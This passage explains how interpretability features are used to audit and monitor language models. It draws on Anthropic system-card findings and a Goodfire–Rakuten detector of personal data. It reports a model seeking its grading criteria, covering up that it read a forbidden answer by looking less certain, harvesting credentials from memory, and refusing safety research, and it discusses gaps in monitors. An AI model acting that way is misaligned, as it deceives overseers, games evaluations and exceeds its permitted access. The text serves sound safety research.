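Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model that includes its safety test results, describes which features became more or less active over post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. Features for AI in science fiction became less active in simulated situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern. The same analysis of the earlier Claude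 Sonnet 4.5 had caused concern because it revealed a dramatic increase in awareness of being tested. However, the researchers examined only the features that changed most, and a problem confined to rare situations might barely affect the averages.

Anthropic also used features to check whether a refusal was sincere. Opus 4.6 had declined to do a piece of AI safety research, saying it would undermine safety tests, and Anthropic was concerned that this was a cover story. Features for harmful requests and deception were active while the model read the request, but no further features for concealment or false excuses became active when it gave its reason. Anthropic took this as evidence that the refusal was genuine. The lack of further active features is the weaker part of the evidence, because a dictionary can lack a feature for a concept the model knows, as with the London boroughs in Claude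 3 Sonnet.

Anthropic used features to monitor transcripts from the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview. It picked features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and recorded each feature's highest activation on every sampled transcript. It flagged a transcript as suspicious if this value fell in the top 1% of a reference set. A program based on Claude sorted the suspicious transcripts into clusters. Anthropic discarded clusters where, for example, the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

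The sorting matters because checking many features can flag many ordinary transcripts. If 100 features each independently flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, 63% would have at least one flag. Long transcripts also get more flags, because they give each feature more chances to reach a high value.

The system still found a "strategic manipulation" feature that fired while the model searched its files for the criteria by which a program would grade its work. In another case, the model wrote an overly broad database query that returned an answer it had been told not to read. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model widened its confidence interval to look less certain. The model's written reasoning already revealed the cover-up,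 so the features mainly added evidence about when the intention arose.

In one session, the model had searched a running program's memory for passwords and similar credentials. Steering an "unsafe and risky code" feature in either direction reduced this searching. Lowering the feature made the model use ordinary methods instead, while raising it made the model refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the dangerous action and its badness. An auditor therefore can't assume that a feature active during bad behaviour promotes that behaviour.

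Anthropic also found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation changed over post-training and how strongly the feature affected behaviour. This is a serious problem for the second step of the procedure, which ranks features by such changes. The persona study avoided the problem by steering with 1,000 candidate features. In some of Anthropic's cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases or commands explained the behaviour better than any feature.

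Interest in these methods is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards monitoring them and investigating incidents.

### Rakuten's detector of personal data

Once auditors know what to watch for, they can use features as inputs to a detector. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, written in 2025 with the Japanese technology company Rakuten, describes what it calls the first known business use of SAEs as a safeguard for language models. The detector finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, and an SAE with 32,768 features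 encodes Llama's activations. A classifier then uses these features to classify every token, without needing feature labels or a map.

For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifier only on artificial messages. On real messages, it found more of the personal data than probes on Llama's raw activations did. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, found as many items as the classifier when the boundaries had to be exactly right, and more when finding half of an item's tokens was enough. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that a company can add new detectors to the same model at little extra cost.

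The detector was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than using larger models such as GPT-5 Mini or Claude Opus 4.1 to reach comparable accuracy. Probes on raw activations would save as much, because the saving comes from using a small model.

The result differs from those of Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues, whose SAE probes mostly had no such advantage. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including classifying single tokens instead of whole texts, a narrower dictionary, and the large amount of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. In a separate test on only artificial English messages, the SAE probes did not outperform the ordinary ones.
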